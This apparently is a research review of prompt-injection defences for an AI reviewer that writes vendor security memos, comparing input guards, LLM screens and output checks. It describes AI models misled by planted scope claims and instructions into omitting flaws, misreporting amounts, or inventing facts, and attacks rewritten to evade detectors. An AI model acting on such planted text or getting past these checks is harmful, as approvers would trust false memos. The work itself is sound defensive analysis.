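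Phrasing mattered far more. Adding one stock phrase from well-known injections raised the average score of the larger Prompt Guard 2 model from 0.04 to 0.94, while adding a standard legal opening barely changed it. Most guards had learned the vocabulary of chatbot attacks, which someone drafting a contract clause has no reason to use.

The same thing happened when the researchers had GPT-6 Astra Light, a model from a different company, write new attacks without seeing the original ones. Most guards did about as well as before, but PIGuard and ProtectAI v1 did much worse. In the earlier test, 28 of ProtectAI v1's 29 catches were of a single type of instruction, so it had probably picked up on particular phrases in those instructions.

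Training a detector on more examples of attacks won't necessarily fix this. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on the records and messages that software tools return to AI agents. With thresholds set to allow 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in a benchmark that resembled its training data, but only 2.1% in another. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions used in a third test, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the attacks inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of outputs with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those with new attacks. It had learned what a whole attacked input looks like, so having trained on an attack helped little once the surrounding text changed.

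False alarms also depend on the type of document. Horizon Labs wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of Liu's tool outputs but 12% to 15% of the contracts. Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged at most 1% of contracts but 75% of the clean papers in *LongPIBench*, although the two studies may have divided the text differently. A hospital has to measure a guard's false alarm rate on vendor files it knows to be clean, because it can't rely on the rate from a product page.

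### Influence that contains no instruction

The vendor's claim that all findings from before March are superseded is not an instruction, so a guard trained to find instructions would miss it. The three scope claims in the contract study aren't instructions either. Two are that lawyers have already settled the matter, and the third is that the relevant terms are in another document and outside the review.

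Heimann and colleagues say that every guard scored zero on these claims, but their detailed results show that three guards flagged at least one. DistilBERT and deepset flagged all three claims, but they flagged nearly everything. Prompt Guard 1 flagged one when the claim stood alone, but inside contracts it flagged that claim only 2% of the time, the same rate as for the harmless controls. The other eight guards flagged none, even without surrounding text. On the confidentiality question, every guard's paired AUC for scope claims was between 0.45 and 0.63, which is close to guessing. Adjusting the threshold wouldn't help, because the claims score no higher than ordinary contract text.

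The guards weren't designed to check whether a scope claim is true, and the claim's wording doesn't show it. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested 120 pairs in which the same sentence was harmless in one context and malicious in the other. A small model with access to the user's question and the surrounding context classified both cases correctly in 75.0% of pairs, compared with 9.2% to 54.2% for screens without that access. Even the better model would need page 31 alongside the vendor's claim, and a screen that reads one window at a time might not have both.

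Planted text of this general kind can still work on recent reviewer models. In tests by Liu and colleagues, false claims of authority produced the intended result 61% of the time with GPT-5.6, averaged over the four types of document, compared with 8% when nothing was planted. The planted text usually also included a request for a result, so a scope claim alone could work less often.

False statements that contain no instructions are even further from what a guard checks for. Heimann and colleagues left them out, reasoning that catching them requires checking each answer against the text it cites. Most of the hidden text in the résumé study consisted of such statements.

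### A large language model as the screen

The strongest evidence in favour of input screens comes from the same contract study. Heimann and colleagues gave two general-purpose models from Anthropic a description of what counts as manipulation and asked them to judge each window. The larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, reached a paired AUC of 1.000 on both collections with no false positives. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.982 and 0.969. Both models scored well above any guard. On the 504 sentences, Opus's flag rate was 97.9 percentage points higher for harmful instructions than for harmless ones. The text therefore contained the information needed to recognise these instructions, even though the guards performed worse.

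Haiku wrongly flagged the harmless request to state the contract's date about 80% of the time. The researchers fixed this with a *cascade*, in which Haiku reads every window and Opus rechecks only those Haiku flags. The cascade flagged no clean contracts and none of the harmless requests, and it cost 6.5 times less than using Opus throughout. It caught 90.0% of the attempts to direct the review, the same as Haiku alone.

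Paired AUC measures whether an attack raises the score, so a screen with a perfect paired AUC can still miss attacks. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as a success even if both scores are below the threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) draws the same distinction between ranking attacks above clean text and deciding well whether to allow or block. The cascade's 90.0% is more useful to the hospital than the paired AUC.

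Opus's false-positive rate of zero also rests on less evidence than it appears to. The table gives the rates as shares of all 683 and 510 contracts, but no whole number of contracts out of those totals gives Haiku's rates of 1.67% and 5.00%. Those rates match 1 and 3 out of 60, so the researchers probably tested the Claude models only on the 60 contracts from each set that they used for the attacks. If so, Opus had no false positives on 120 contracts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%.

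The checks are still weakest on scope claims. Both Claude models caught some of them and did clearly better than the guards, but they did worse on them than on instructions. Haiku caught more than Opus, which the researchers describe as too strict about what counts as a scope claim. This is a problem for the cascade, because Opus can overrule Haiku when Haiku has correctly flagged one.

All three researchers work for Ivo AI, a contract-review company, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such reviews can be made safe. They published their test passages and prompts and repeated the main tests on public contracts, so others can check much of the work. A more serious limitation is that the researchers fixed the passages in advance and didn't rewrite them to get past Claude, as a determined vendor might.

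A detection rate measured against fixed text is best read as an upper limit, because new text can be written to escape the check. In a study of AI peer review, *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted hidden instructions in 100 conference papers and asked DeepSeek-Chat to look for them. It found 99% when it checked and scored each paper in one step. As a separate screen it found 88%, or 97% when its prompt also told it that it was a reviewer. When the researchers had a model write new text to escape the one-step check, detection fell to 24%, and 30 of the 100 papers scored more than 1.5 points above their rating without hidden text. DeepSeek-Chat is older and weaker than Opus 4.8, so the size of the fall may not carry over.

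Results also depend on the choice of model and instructions. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (Zhao, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a language model acting as judge flagged every clean paper in the main test. GPT-4o in the same role flagged none of 30 clean papers about attacks on AI systems, which should have been harder to judge, but it found the hidden instructions in only 11 of 17 real preprints. A method that searches for passages resembling known attacks, then has a language model verify them, found the instructions in all 17.

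Even with these reservations, the Claude results make the failures of small guards a weaker argument for an output screen. If a good input screen stops nearly all instructions, the value of also checking the memo depends on how often that check catches the scope claims and other cases that remain.

### Content that never reaches the screen

A guard can also miss planted text because it never receives that part of the file. Liu ran most of his detectors with a fixed limit of 512 to 2,048 tokens and cut off anything beyond it, as the detectors' documentation directs. A screen with a 2,048-token limit would read about three of the 40 pages in the hospital's file. The problem is easy to fix but also easy to overlook, because the screen returns a normal-looking pass.

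The screen and the reviewer model sometimes read different versions of the same file. Zhou and colleagues note that hidden white text doesn't show up if a model reads pictures of the pages. A hospital that screens page images but gives its reviewer model extracted text would miss it. If the hospital instead screened the extracted text and gave the model the images, it would miss anything in a figure, including a scope claim that the vendor has pasted in as a screenshot.

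Extraction can also damage the text it does capture. Heimann and colleagues found words split by stray spaces in 90% of the confidential contracts they sampled and in all of the public ones they sampled. The damage explained only about 3% of the variation in guard scores, so it wasn't the main reason for the false alarms.

Altered figures can raise an AI reviewer's scores even when they contain no words, and text recognition wouldn't catch them. Zhao and colleagues changed the pixels of figures in scientific papers, too slightly for a person to notice, and asked three small open models to review the papers. The average total score, which is the sum of eight ratings out of 10, rose by between 9.2 and 14.1 points, or roughly one to two points per rating.

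Ordinary file processing, such as resizing and compressing the figures, weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The average score increase was still between 7.0 and 9.9 points, about three-quarters of the original increase. Figures made using small models also raised the scores given by three larger models, by 5.0 to 8.9 points. The researchers tested 120 papers, used only open models, and had full access to the inner workings of the small models when making the figures. The tests don't show how a current commercial reviewer model would respond.

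Screens can also look for altered figures. Zhao and colleagues compared each figure with a library of known attacks and found 90.3% of the altered ones. Their method probably also flagged 10% of clean figures, but the rate is uncertain because the published results mix fractions with percentages. A 10% rate would be high for a file with dozens of charts. The hospital could instead remove the figures before the reviewer model reads the file, but the model would then miss any flaw that the vendor reports only in a chart.

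## The argument for a second check, premise by premise

Text like the vendor's sentence about March is what an input screen is most likely to miss. That gives the hospital a reason to want another check, but an output screen is worth having only if it catches what the input screen missed, at an acceptable price. The case for one rests on five premises:

1. Some manipulation passes the input screen.
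2. Manipulation that matters leaves a trace in the memo.
3. An output screen can recognise some of those traces.
4. The two screens do not miss the same cases.
5. The gain exceeds the cost of the false alarms.

The premises about overlap and cost are the doubtful ones, because both depend on numbers that researchers have mostly measured on other tasks.

### Some manipulation passes the input screen

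Few people would dispute this. In the contract tests, the small guards missed nearly every scope claim, and even two Claude models working together missed a tenth of the planted instructions. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) reports a similar result for AI agents, language models that can use tools such as email and file storage. Under the strongest of three published attacks, agents running on three open models carried out the attacker's request in 22% to 30% of tries. With a ProtectAI detector in place, they still did so in 4% to 6% of tries, roughly a fifth as often, even though the attack's wording was public and standard.

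Real attackers are also moving away from standard wording. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which fools people with plausible stories. A vendor's confident remark about the scope of a review fits that description. In an article on its Atlas browser, OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge despite several layers of safeguards.

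A better input screen would help against planted instructions, and the hospital should probably buy one first. If it stopped 99% of them, an output screen would have very few left to catch. But a better detector of instructions doesn't help much with false scope claims, because they look like true ones. Penalties have the same weakness. ICLR's 2026 policy treats hidden instructions to AI reviewers as research misconduct, as Li and colleagues note, but a vendor can defend a sentence in ordinary type as its honest opinion.

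Some misleading memos also don't result from planted text. The reviewer model may overlook page 31 or invent a certificate on its own. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI-written peer reviews, cites a study that lists deference to authority, a preference for long text and invented facts among the weaknesses of AI-assisted review. Memos with such errors mislead the approver as badly as manipulated ones do. An input screen's miss rate for them is 100%, however good the screen, because the errors don't exist until the model writes the memo.

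### Manipulation that matters leaves a trace in the memo

If an approver reads only the memo, planted text can't sway them unless it changes the memo. In that sense the premise is true almost by definition, since a manipulated memo differs from the one the model would otherwise have written. But the screen has no access to that other memo, so it can't compare the two.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies prompt injection attacks, gives the example of a planted instruction that makes an AI agent report the total of a $500 invoice as $50. The agent still produces the summary its user asked for, and only the amount is wrong, so a careful reader of the summary would find nothing odd. The problem with the hospital's memo is even harder to spot, because the memo leaves out two flaws.

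Both errors are visible in the original documents, since the invoice shows $500 and page 31 lists the flaws. The premise therefore holds for a comparison check, which compares the memo with its source, as long as the source contains the correct information. For a memo-only check, which covers only the memo, the premise holds only when the manipulation leaves something odd in the text, such as a contradiction or an instruction to the approver. A change of tone is poor evidence of manipulation because AI reviewers are generous even without manipulation.

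Citations don't fully solve this. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping assistant that has to quote a customer review for every advantage and drawback it lists. The quotations help a reader confirm what the assistant included, but they don't explain why it left another product out, so planted text that discredits a competitor may go unnoticed. Similarly, a hospital memo with a page number beside every finding wouldn't explain why the AI left other findings out.

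Planted text can also do damage that never appears in the memo. If the reviewer model can send email, the vendor's file might get it to forward confidential data while it writes a flawless memo. As *The Devil is in the Context* points out, a correct response doesn't rule out unauthorised side effects. The hospital should address this by taking away the reviewer model's access to email, which it doesn't need for writing memos, rather than by screening its output.

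### An output screen can recognise some traces

The most useful evidence here concerns ordinary mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 Korean texts written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then listed the problems they found in the texts. On average, a single review found 20% to 40% of the planted errors, depending on the model and the instructions.

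Detection rates varied widely by type of error. GPT-5.4 found 58% of factual errors and 53% of internal contradictions, but only 21% of missing functions. Claude and two Gemini models found even fewer of the missing functions. This is discouraging for the hospital, whose problem is an omission. But Song's reviewers had no equivalent of page 31 to check against, so a comparison check is an easier task.

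The natural objection is that the output screen is usually another language model, so whatever fooled the reviewer model may fool it too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues partly agree, saying that detection systems force an attacker to deceive two models instead of one but can't guarantee that they will stop every attack. The screen's exposure depends on what it reads. A memo-only check is exposed only to the vendor's words that remain after the reviewer model's paraphrase, while a comparison check reads the vendor's file directly and is exposed to all of it.

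The checker may also be too lenient if the hospital uses closely related models to write and check the memo. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge answers from 39 models. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), which covers 18 models from six families, also links stronger dependence between models to judges that approve too much.

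Neither study used anything like a security memo, so the size of the effect at the hospital is unknown. The premise is modest and still holds, because a screen that catches a quarter of bad memos detects some traces.

### The two screens do not miss the same cases

Manipulation reaches the approver only if it gets past both screens:

share reaching the approver = input miss rate × output miss rate among input misses

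The argument for a second check depends on how often the output screen fails on cases the input screen has already missed. This rate may be much higher than the output screen's overall failure rate. One minus this rate is the *marginal catch rate*, the share of the input screen's misses that the output screen catches.

Take some invented numbers. A group of hospitals receives 10,000 vendor files, and without any screening 100 of them would lead to manipulated memos. The input screen stops 60 of the 100. The supplier of an output screen has tested it on all 100 manipulated memos and found that it catches 50. If the two screens' misses were independent, the output screen would catch half of the remaining 40, leaving 20. Suppose it catches only 25% of them. It then stops 10 and leaves 30:

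0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30

The supplier's 50% figure is still correct. But 40 of those 50 catches come from files that the input screen would have stopped, so the reviewer model would never have written those memos.

Two screens can overlap like this even if they share no technology, because some manipulation is harder to detect at both stages. A scope claim is hard for the input screen to catch because it contains no instruction, and hard for the output screen because it tends to produce an omission. A blunt command to recommend approval is easier to spot in the file, and may also produce a memo whose praise doesn't fit its findings.

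### How often models share errors

If both screens use language models, shared blind spots add to the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against about 13% for random guessing. On another leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend across 130 models.

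Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, with nobody trying to fool the models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. That probably overstates the models' shared blind spots, because any quirk in a human rating counts as an error for every model.

Later studies look at models used as judges, which is closer to screening. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independence would predict fewer than one. When the nine agreed unanimously, they were right 91% of the time. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number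 of independent judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Newer models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The estimate is rough because there were so few errors, but even the low end of the 95% range for the correlation between their errors was 0.42. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, with a correlation of 0.07.

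The hospitals' example shows what such correlations would cost. If the two screens miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the manipulated cases, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

With m₁ = 0.4 and m₂ = 0.5, this gives the results below. The correlation for Song's pair follows from the published counts.

| Source of the correlation | Correlation | Reaching the approver, of 100 | Marginal catch rate |
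|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 0 | 20 | 50% |
| A leading model and a small open one (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 22 | 46% |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 25 | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (Song) | 0.31 | 28 | 31% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 30 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 34 | 16% |

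The invented marginal catch rate of 25% is therefore towards the pessimistic end of the range that published correlations imply. The small open model looks attractive only because every row assumes that the output screen catches half of all manipulated memos. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, small open models chose the better answer only 66% of the time, so a hospital that used one might get a more independent screen but lose most of the catches.

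Song's counts also give the closest thing to a measured marginal catch rate. One Claude review missed 94 of the 150 planted errors. GPT-5.4 found 64 of the 150 (43%), but only 29 of the 94 that Claude had missed (31%). A second Claude review found 8 of the 94 (9%). Adding a GPT-5.4 review was clearly more useful than repeating the Claude review, but two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as one review from each model, so the advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using a different model. A program matched findings to errors by location and keywords, and Song didn't check the matches by hand.

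All these correlations describe models that examine the same text, usually to answer the same question. The hospital's two screens would do different jobs. The input screen looks for an attempt to influence the review, while a comparison check can test whether the memo mentions every critical flaw in the file. The comparison check could find the two flaws on page 31 without detecting the sentence about March. This difference is the best reason to hope for less overlap than the table suggests, although nobody has shown it for review memos.

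Changing only the type of model may achieve less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of automated judge. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of those errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters, which no choice of model would fix.

Majority-vote results can also understate how well a panel of judges would work at an approval gate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives. At an approval gate, one flag from either screen is enough to make a person look,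 so a problem that only one screen catches still gets reviewed, but a false alarm from either screen also triggers a review.

### How to measure the marginal catch rate

The hospital could measure the rate directly with paired documents. Staff would take vendor files whose flaws they know and make two versions of each, one clean and one with the same facts plus planted text. They would run the input screen at its normal settings on the versions with planted text and set aside every file it stopped. The reviewer model would then write several memos from each remaining file and several from its clean version.

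People who don't know which version a memo came from would record its findings and recommendation. Comparing the two sets would show which attacks had changed the memos. Only then would the output screen run, on both sets, giving

marginal catch rate = manipulated memos flagged / all manipulated memos from files the input screen missed

The memos from clean files show how often the screen raises a false alarm. Without that rate, the screen can look more effective than it is. A screen that flags 30% of manipulated memos and 28% of their clean counterparts has detected very little manipulation. Staff should count honest errors in the clean memos separately, since flagging them is useful.

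The hospital should include plenty of files that deserve a refusal, because an attack has little room to show an effect on documents that already score well. Teo and colleagues planted praise in papers that ICLR had rejected, but the unaltered versions already scored above borderline acceptance, perhaps because the authors had improved them since. Teo and colleagues also found that one review system usually cut papers off before the conclusion, where they had planted the text, so they added the text directly to that model's input. That is sensible for testing a reviewer model, but to measure a marginal catch rate, the hospital should leave its pipeline unchanged, because planted text that never reaches the model can't affect the memo.

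The test needs a lot of files, especially if the input screen is good. Suppose the input screen misses 10% of attacks and 60% of the missed ones change the memo. A thousand attacked files would then yield only 60 manipulated memos, at one memo per file. If the output screen caught 15 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 37%. Showing that the false alarm rate is probably below 0.2% would take another 1,500 or so clean memos without a single flag. The marginal catch rate also applies only to the attacks that staff thought of, and a vendor who learned how the output screen worked could get more attacks past it.

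### The gain exceeds the cost of the false alarms

In the hospitals' example, 9,900 of the 10,000 memos are sound. If the output screen has a false positive rate of 2%, it flags 198 of the sound memos while catching 10 manipulated ones, so only about 5% of its flags are correct. At a false positive rate of 0.2%, it flags about 20 sound memos, and a third of its flags are correct.

A screen can have a low error rate and still be wrong most of the time, because manipulation is rare. If b is the share of memos that would be manipulated without screening, m the input miss rate, c the marginal catch rate and f the false positive rate, then

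share of flags that are correct = bmc / (bmc + (1 − b)f)

The 1% base rate is invented, but about 1% of the résumés in the hireEZ study contained hidden text. Only about seven in 10,000 contained explicit commands. The table keeps the other numbers from the example, adds a lower base rate, and includes an assumed half hour for a person to look into each flag.

| Manipulated per 10,000 | False positive rate | Caught | False alarms | Correct flags | Hours per catch |
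|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 10 | 198 | 5% | 10 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 10 | 20 | 34% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2% | 1 | 200 | 0.5% | 100 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1 | 20 | 5% | 10 |

Ten hours of work is worth spending if it keeps two critical flaws out of a hospital network. It may be too much for an employer sifting job applications, where one exaggerated CV does limited harm. The gain is also smaller than the table shows, because the approver might have caught some of these memos without help. A better input screen weakens the case for an output screen further. If the input screen stopped 90 of the 100 instead of 60, an output screen with the same marginal catch rate would catch two or three memos and still raise the same 198 false alarms.

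The harm from a false alarm depends on how the screen handles flagged material. In the agent tests by Yu and colleagues, the ProtectAI detector rejected material automatically. With no attack under way, an agent built on Qwen3-32B completed 84% of its ordinary tasks without the detector and 37% with it. A screen that only asks a person to take a second look would do much less damage, but each false alarm would take some of that person's time.

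Counting the model's own errors can change this calculation substantially. Suppose 5% of the 9,900 unmanipulated memos contain a serious error, and the output screen also catches a quarter of those. It would then catch about 124 of these memos as well as the 10 manipulated ones, with 188 false alarms at the 2% rate. About 42% of its flags would be correct, up from 5%. On these numbers, the screen would serve the hospital mainly as quality control and would occasionally catch an attack.

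The argument's weak point is its assumption that the false positive rate stays at 2%. A screen that looks for any serious error has more chances to raise a false alarm. In Song's experiment, on average at most 35% of a review's findings matched a planted error, even though every text contained five. Some of the other findings may have been real errors that nobody had planted, but a hospital shouldn't count on that.

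### Whether better design could replace screening

A rival view is that the hospital should stop trying to recognise manipulation and instead build a system in which manipulation can do no harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a good case for this. They point out that filters are educated guesses, so a determined attacker will eventually get past them. They argue that once a model has read untrusted text, its designers should make it impossible for that text to trigger any consequential action.

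In one design, an agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks the agent to email today's schedule to her boss, text planted in the calendar can't add a second recipient or delete a file, but it can still change the body of the email.

In another design, applied here to résumé screening, a model that never reads the résumés writes a summary template with blanks, such as years of experience. Isolated models then read one résumé each and fill in the blanks. A planted instruction can't reach the first model or harm another candidate, but it can make an isolated model report more experience than the applicant has, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge. At the hospital, a planted instruction could make the isolated model enter zero for the number of open critical flaws.

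Defences that monitor what an agent does have the same limit. Yu and colleagues show untrusted text to a model, and if the model doesn't try to use a tool, their method treats the text as "deemed safe" and passes it on. Combined with a step that extracts only the data an agent needs, this kept the average success rate of the attacks they tested below 0.4%. The vendor's sentence about March would still pass, because it triggers no tool. Yu and colleagues admit a related gap, in which planted text supplies a false payment address and the agent makes an authorised payment to the wrong person. *AttriGuard* (2026), which also examines tool use, explicitly excludes attacks that work through text alone and gives a biased paper review as its example.

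These designs don't protect the memo, because the reviewer model only writes and the approver makes the consequential decision. Restricting the model's tools doesn't protect that decision, since a summary can be false even when the model obeys every restriction.

Good design is still useful because it prevents side effects that an output screen can't detect and limits how much of the vendor's language reaches the approver. The hospital could have the reviewer model fill in a form with numbers, dates and page references before writing any prose. A fixed form leaves out whatever its designers didn't think to ask, but a comparison check can test "open critical flaws: 0" against page 31 far more easily than it can test two pages of praise for the vendor's encryption.

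## Checks that read only the memo

A memo-only check can take very little compute because it doesn't read the vendor's 40 pages. Some of these checks are a few lines of ordinary code, while others need a second language model.

Suppose the hospital has adopted a form, so its memo now opens with fixed fields. The recommendation field contains "approve", and the open critical flaws field contains 0. Two pages of prose follow, mostly about the vendor's encryption. The memo still omits the two flaws on page 31, yet it passes every check below.

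### Required fields and permitted values

A program can check a memo's form without interpreting its content. It confirms that every required field is there, that the recommendation is "approve", "refuse" or "send back", and that the number of flaws is a whole number. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a study of language models that detect phishing websites, describes a check of this kind that repairs small formatting errors and treats large ones as possible signs of manipulation. The check is most useful against attacks that don't change the model's verdict but garble its output so that the next program can't read it.

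At the hospital, this check would catch planted text that made the reviewer model write something other than a review, such as a thank-you letter to the vendor. It can't detect when a permitted value is wrong.

An experiment at the job site Indeed shows that an attack can change a model's answers without breaking their required format. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy (2025) had language models compare résumés with employers' criteria. For each criterion, the model gave a label from 0 to 4, where 0 meant that the résumé contained no evidence that the applicant met it. Without planted text, about a third of the labels were 0, and an attack succeeded if it significantly reduced that share. The software forced every answer into the required format, so the labels stayed between 0 and 4 whether or not an attack worked. A better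 model resisted all ten planted texts in the study, as did a smaller one with warnings and other precautions, although the researchers had fixed those texts in advance.

Forcing the format makes the hospital's memos tidier, but it leaves a format check with almost nothing to catch, because the model will produce valid fields even when it follows planted text.

In some runs, Akdemir and Levy added a yes-or-no field in which the model had to report whether the résumé contained an attempt at manipulation. The hospital could add the same field and hold back any memo with a "yes". This takes almost no extra work, but the answer comes from the model that has just read the planted text, and DeepSeek-V3 often failed to report hidden text in the medical manuscripts. The model may also not classify the vendor's sentence about March as manipulation.

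The hospital's memo has all its fields, and 0 is a permitted number of flaws.

### Whether the output answers the assigned task

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) calls the idea behind such checks *response-based detection*. A developer who builds an application for one task knows what a valid answer looks like. For example, if a spam filter returns anything other than "spam" or "non-spam", something in the message has probably replaced the task.

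The researchers tested this with GPT-4 on seven tasks. They used each task both as the application's real job and as the replacement job in the planted text, which gave 49 combinations. The table shows how often response-based detection missed the strongest attack in the study and how often it flagged clean text.

| The application's real job | Attacks missed | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
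| Spotting duplicate sentences | 16% | 0% |
| Detecting hate speech | 15% | 13% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 16% | 0% |
| Classifying sentiment | 16% | 3% |
| Detecting spam | 17% | 6% |
| Correcting grammar | 100% | 0% |
| Summarising | 100% | 0% |

For the five jobs that have a short list of valid answers, the miss rates are close to one in seven. Each rate is an average over seven planted tasks, one of which was the same as the application's real job. The rates are therefore consistent with a detector that catches nearly every attempt to substitute a different job but misses every attempt to get a different answer to the same job. The researchers name this as a key limitation of the method. The detector missed every planted task for grammar correction and summarising, because those jobs have no short list of valid answers.

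A review memo has both weaknesses. It is free text, like a summary, and the vendor still wants the hospital to receive a review, but a more favourable one. Using a newer model than GPT-4, which is long out of date, wouldn't help here, because a favourable review is a valid answer whichever model writes it.

The same benchmark includes a related method, known-answer detection. Before the real task starts, the developer gives the model the suspect text and asks it to repeat a secret code. If the model doesn't repeat the code, the text has probably overridden the developer's instruction. The method missed at most 12% of attempts using the strongest attack on any task, but up to 86% of attempts using other attacks. The vendor's sentence doesn't override any instruction, so the model would repeat the code and later leave out the flaws.

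A current descendant, *Persona Guardrail* (2026), replaces the list of valid answers with a language model's judgement. The model compares each response with a description of what the application is for and a list of things it must not do, such as disclose confidential information. This works on free text and would reject the letter of thanks. But the hospital's application is meant to produce security memos that recommend approval, so such a memo would fit the description. *Persona Guardrail* also uses the same Qwen model to check inputs and outputs, because one model is simpler to run, so the two checks are more likely to miss the same cases.

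### Cleaning the memo before display

Planted text can get the reviewer model to put links or invisible characters into a memo. If the hospital displays memos in a web browser, planted text can also get the model to insert an image that the browser fetches from the vendor's site.

Before the memo is displayed, a cleaning program allows a short list of formatting, such as headings and tables, and turns everything else into plain visible text. It also deletes invisible characters, blocks outside images and shows web addresses without making them clickable.

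Products sold as AI guardrails may not do this job. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) examines applications in which a model's output sets off older kinds of attack, for instance when a program runs a database command that the model has written. The researchers found that, apart from a check on database commands, the checks in Guardrails AI, a toolkit for checking model output, didn't directly apply to most of their cases. Newer models often refuse to write plainly destructive commands, but the researchers warn against relying on this because it varies with the model and the wording of the attack. The hospital would do better to clean the memo with the same tools web developers use on comments from strangers.

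Cleaning is probably the most dependable of the memo-only checks, because it doesn't have to recognise an attack. It disables every link, including harmless ones, so the vendor gains nothing by disguising one. The program should also log what it removes. If nobody asked for links in the memo, a link to the vendor's server is a good reason to look at the file.

The hospital's memo contains no links, images or invisible characters, so cleaning changes nothing.

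### Text addressed to the approver

A manipulated memo may also state that the annexes need no checking. A memo should only describe the file and recommend a decision, so the hospital can look for sentences about which pages the approver should skip.

Searching for stock phrases is the easiest way to do this, but it would catch only familiar wording, like the five text patterns in the contract study. A language model can judge whom a passage addresses and what it asks for. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test at the ICLR 2025 conference, where an AI system sent referees suggestions for improving their reviews. The test rejected any suggestion that advised the paper's author instead of the referee.

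A wider search for text that pushes the approver towards a decision would raise far too many false alarms. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted how many reviews of ICLR papers contained endorsements such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution". The instructions hadn't asked for a verdict, and nobody had planted anything. Even so, a rule against such phrases would have flagged 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 21 of 50 by a Qwen model and 16 of 50 by a GPT model. It would also have flagged 44 of 192 reviews by people. The hospital should search only for instructions about how to conduct the review, not for praise.

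Its own memo recommends approval in the field provided and gives the approver no other advice. Omitting the flaws has much the same effect as telling the approver not to open page 31, but it leaves no such instruction in the memo for a check to find.

### Agreement between findings and recommendation

A memo that lists two open critical flaws and recommends approval contradicts itself. If memos use fixed fields, a single rule can catch this by requiring a written reason whenever the recommendation is "approve" and the number of open critical flaws is above zero.

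For prose, a language model has to make the comparison. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) instructs the model to award points if the text of a review justifies its overall rating, and if that rating reasonably reflects the separate ratings for soundness, presentation and contribution. The researchers used the points to sort reviews by quality, not to expose attacks.

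The check should work best on planted text that changes the verdict but not the findings. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found roughly this pattern on average. When researchers planted requests for favourable reviews in 1,441 papers, the average rating rose by about 0.35 points to 7.21, while the topics and vocabulary of the reviews hardly changed. A mismatch of a third of a point is far too small to notice in a single review. The average could also combine a few reviews that changed a lot with many that didn't change at all, in which case the similar wording would mainly show that most of the attacks failed.

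Agreement is also a poor test if the model's ratings mean little. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that reviews written entirely by language models rated almost every paper 6 or 7, whatever its quality. If the criticism in such reviews gets harsher for weak papers while the rating stays the same, a strict check will flag many reviews that nobody has manipulated. Some of those flags would be useful because they would identify recommendations that are too generous, but hospital staff would have to spend time on all of them.

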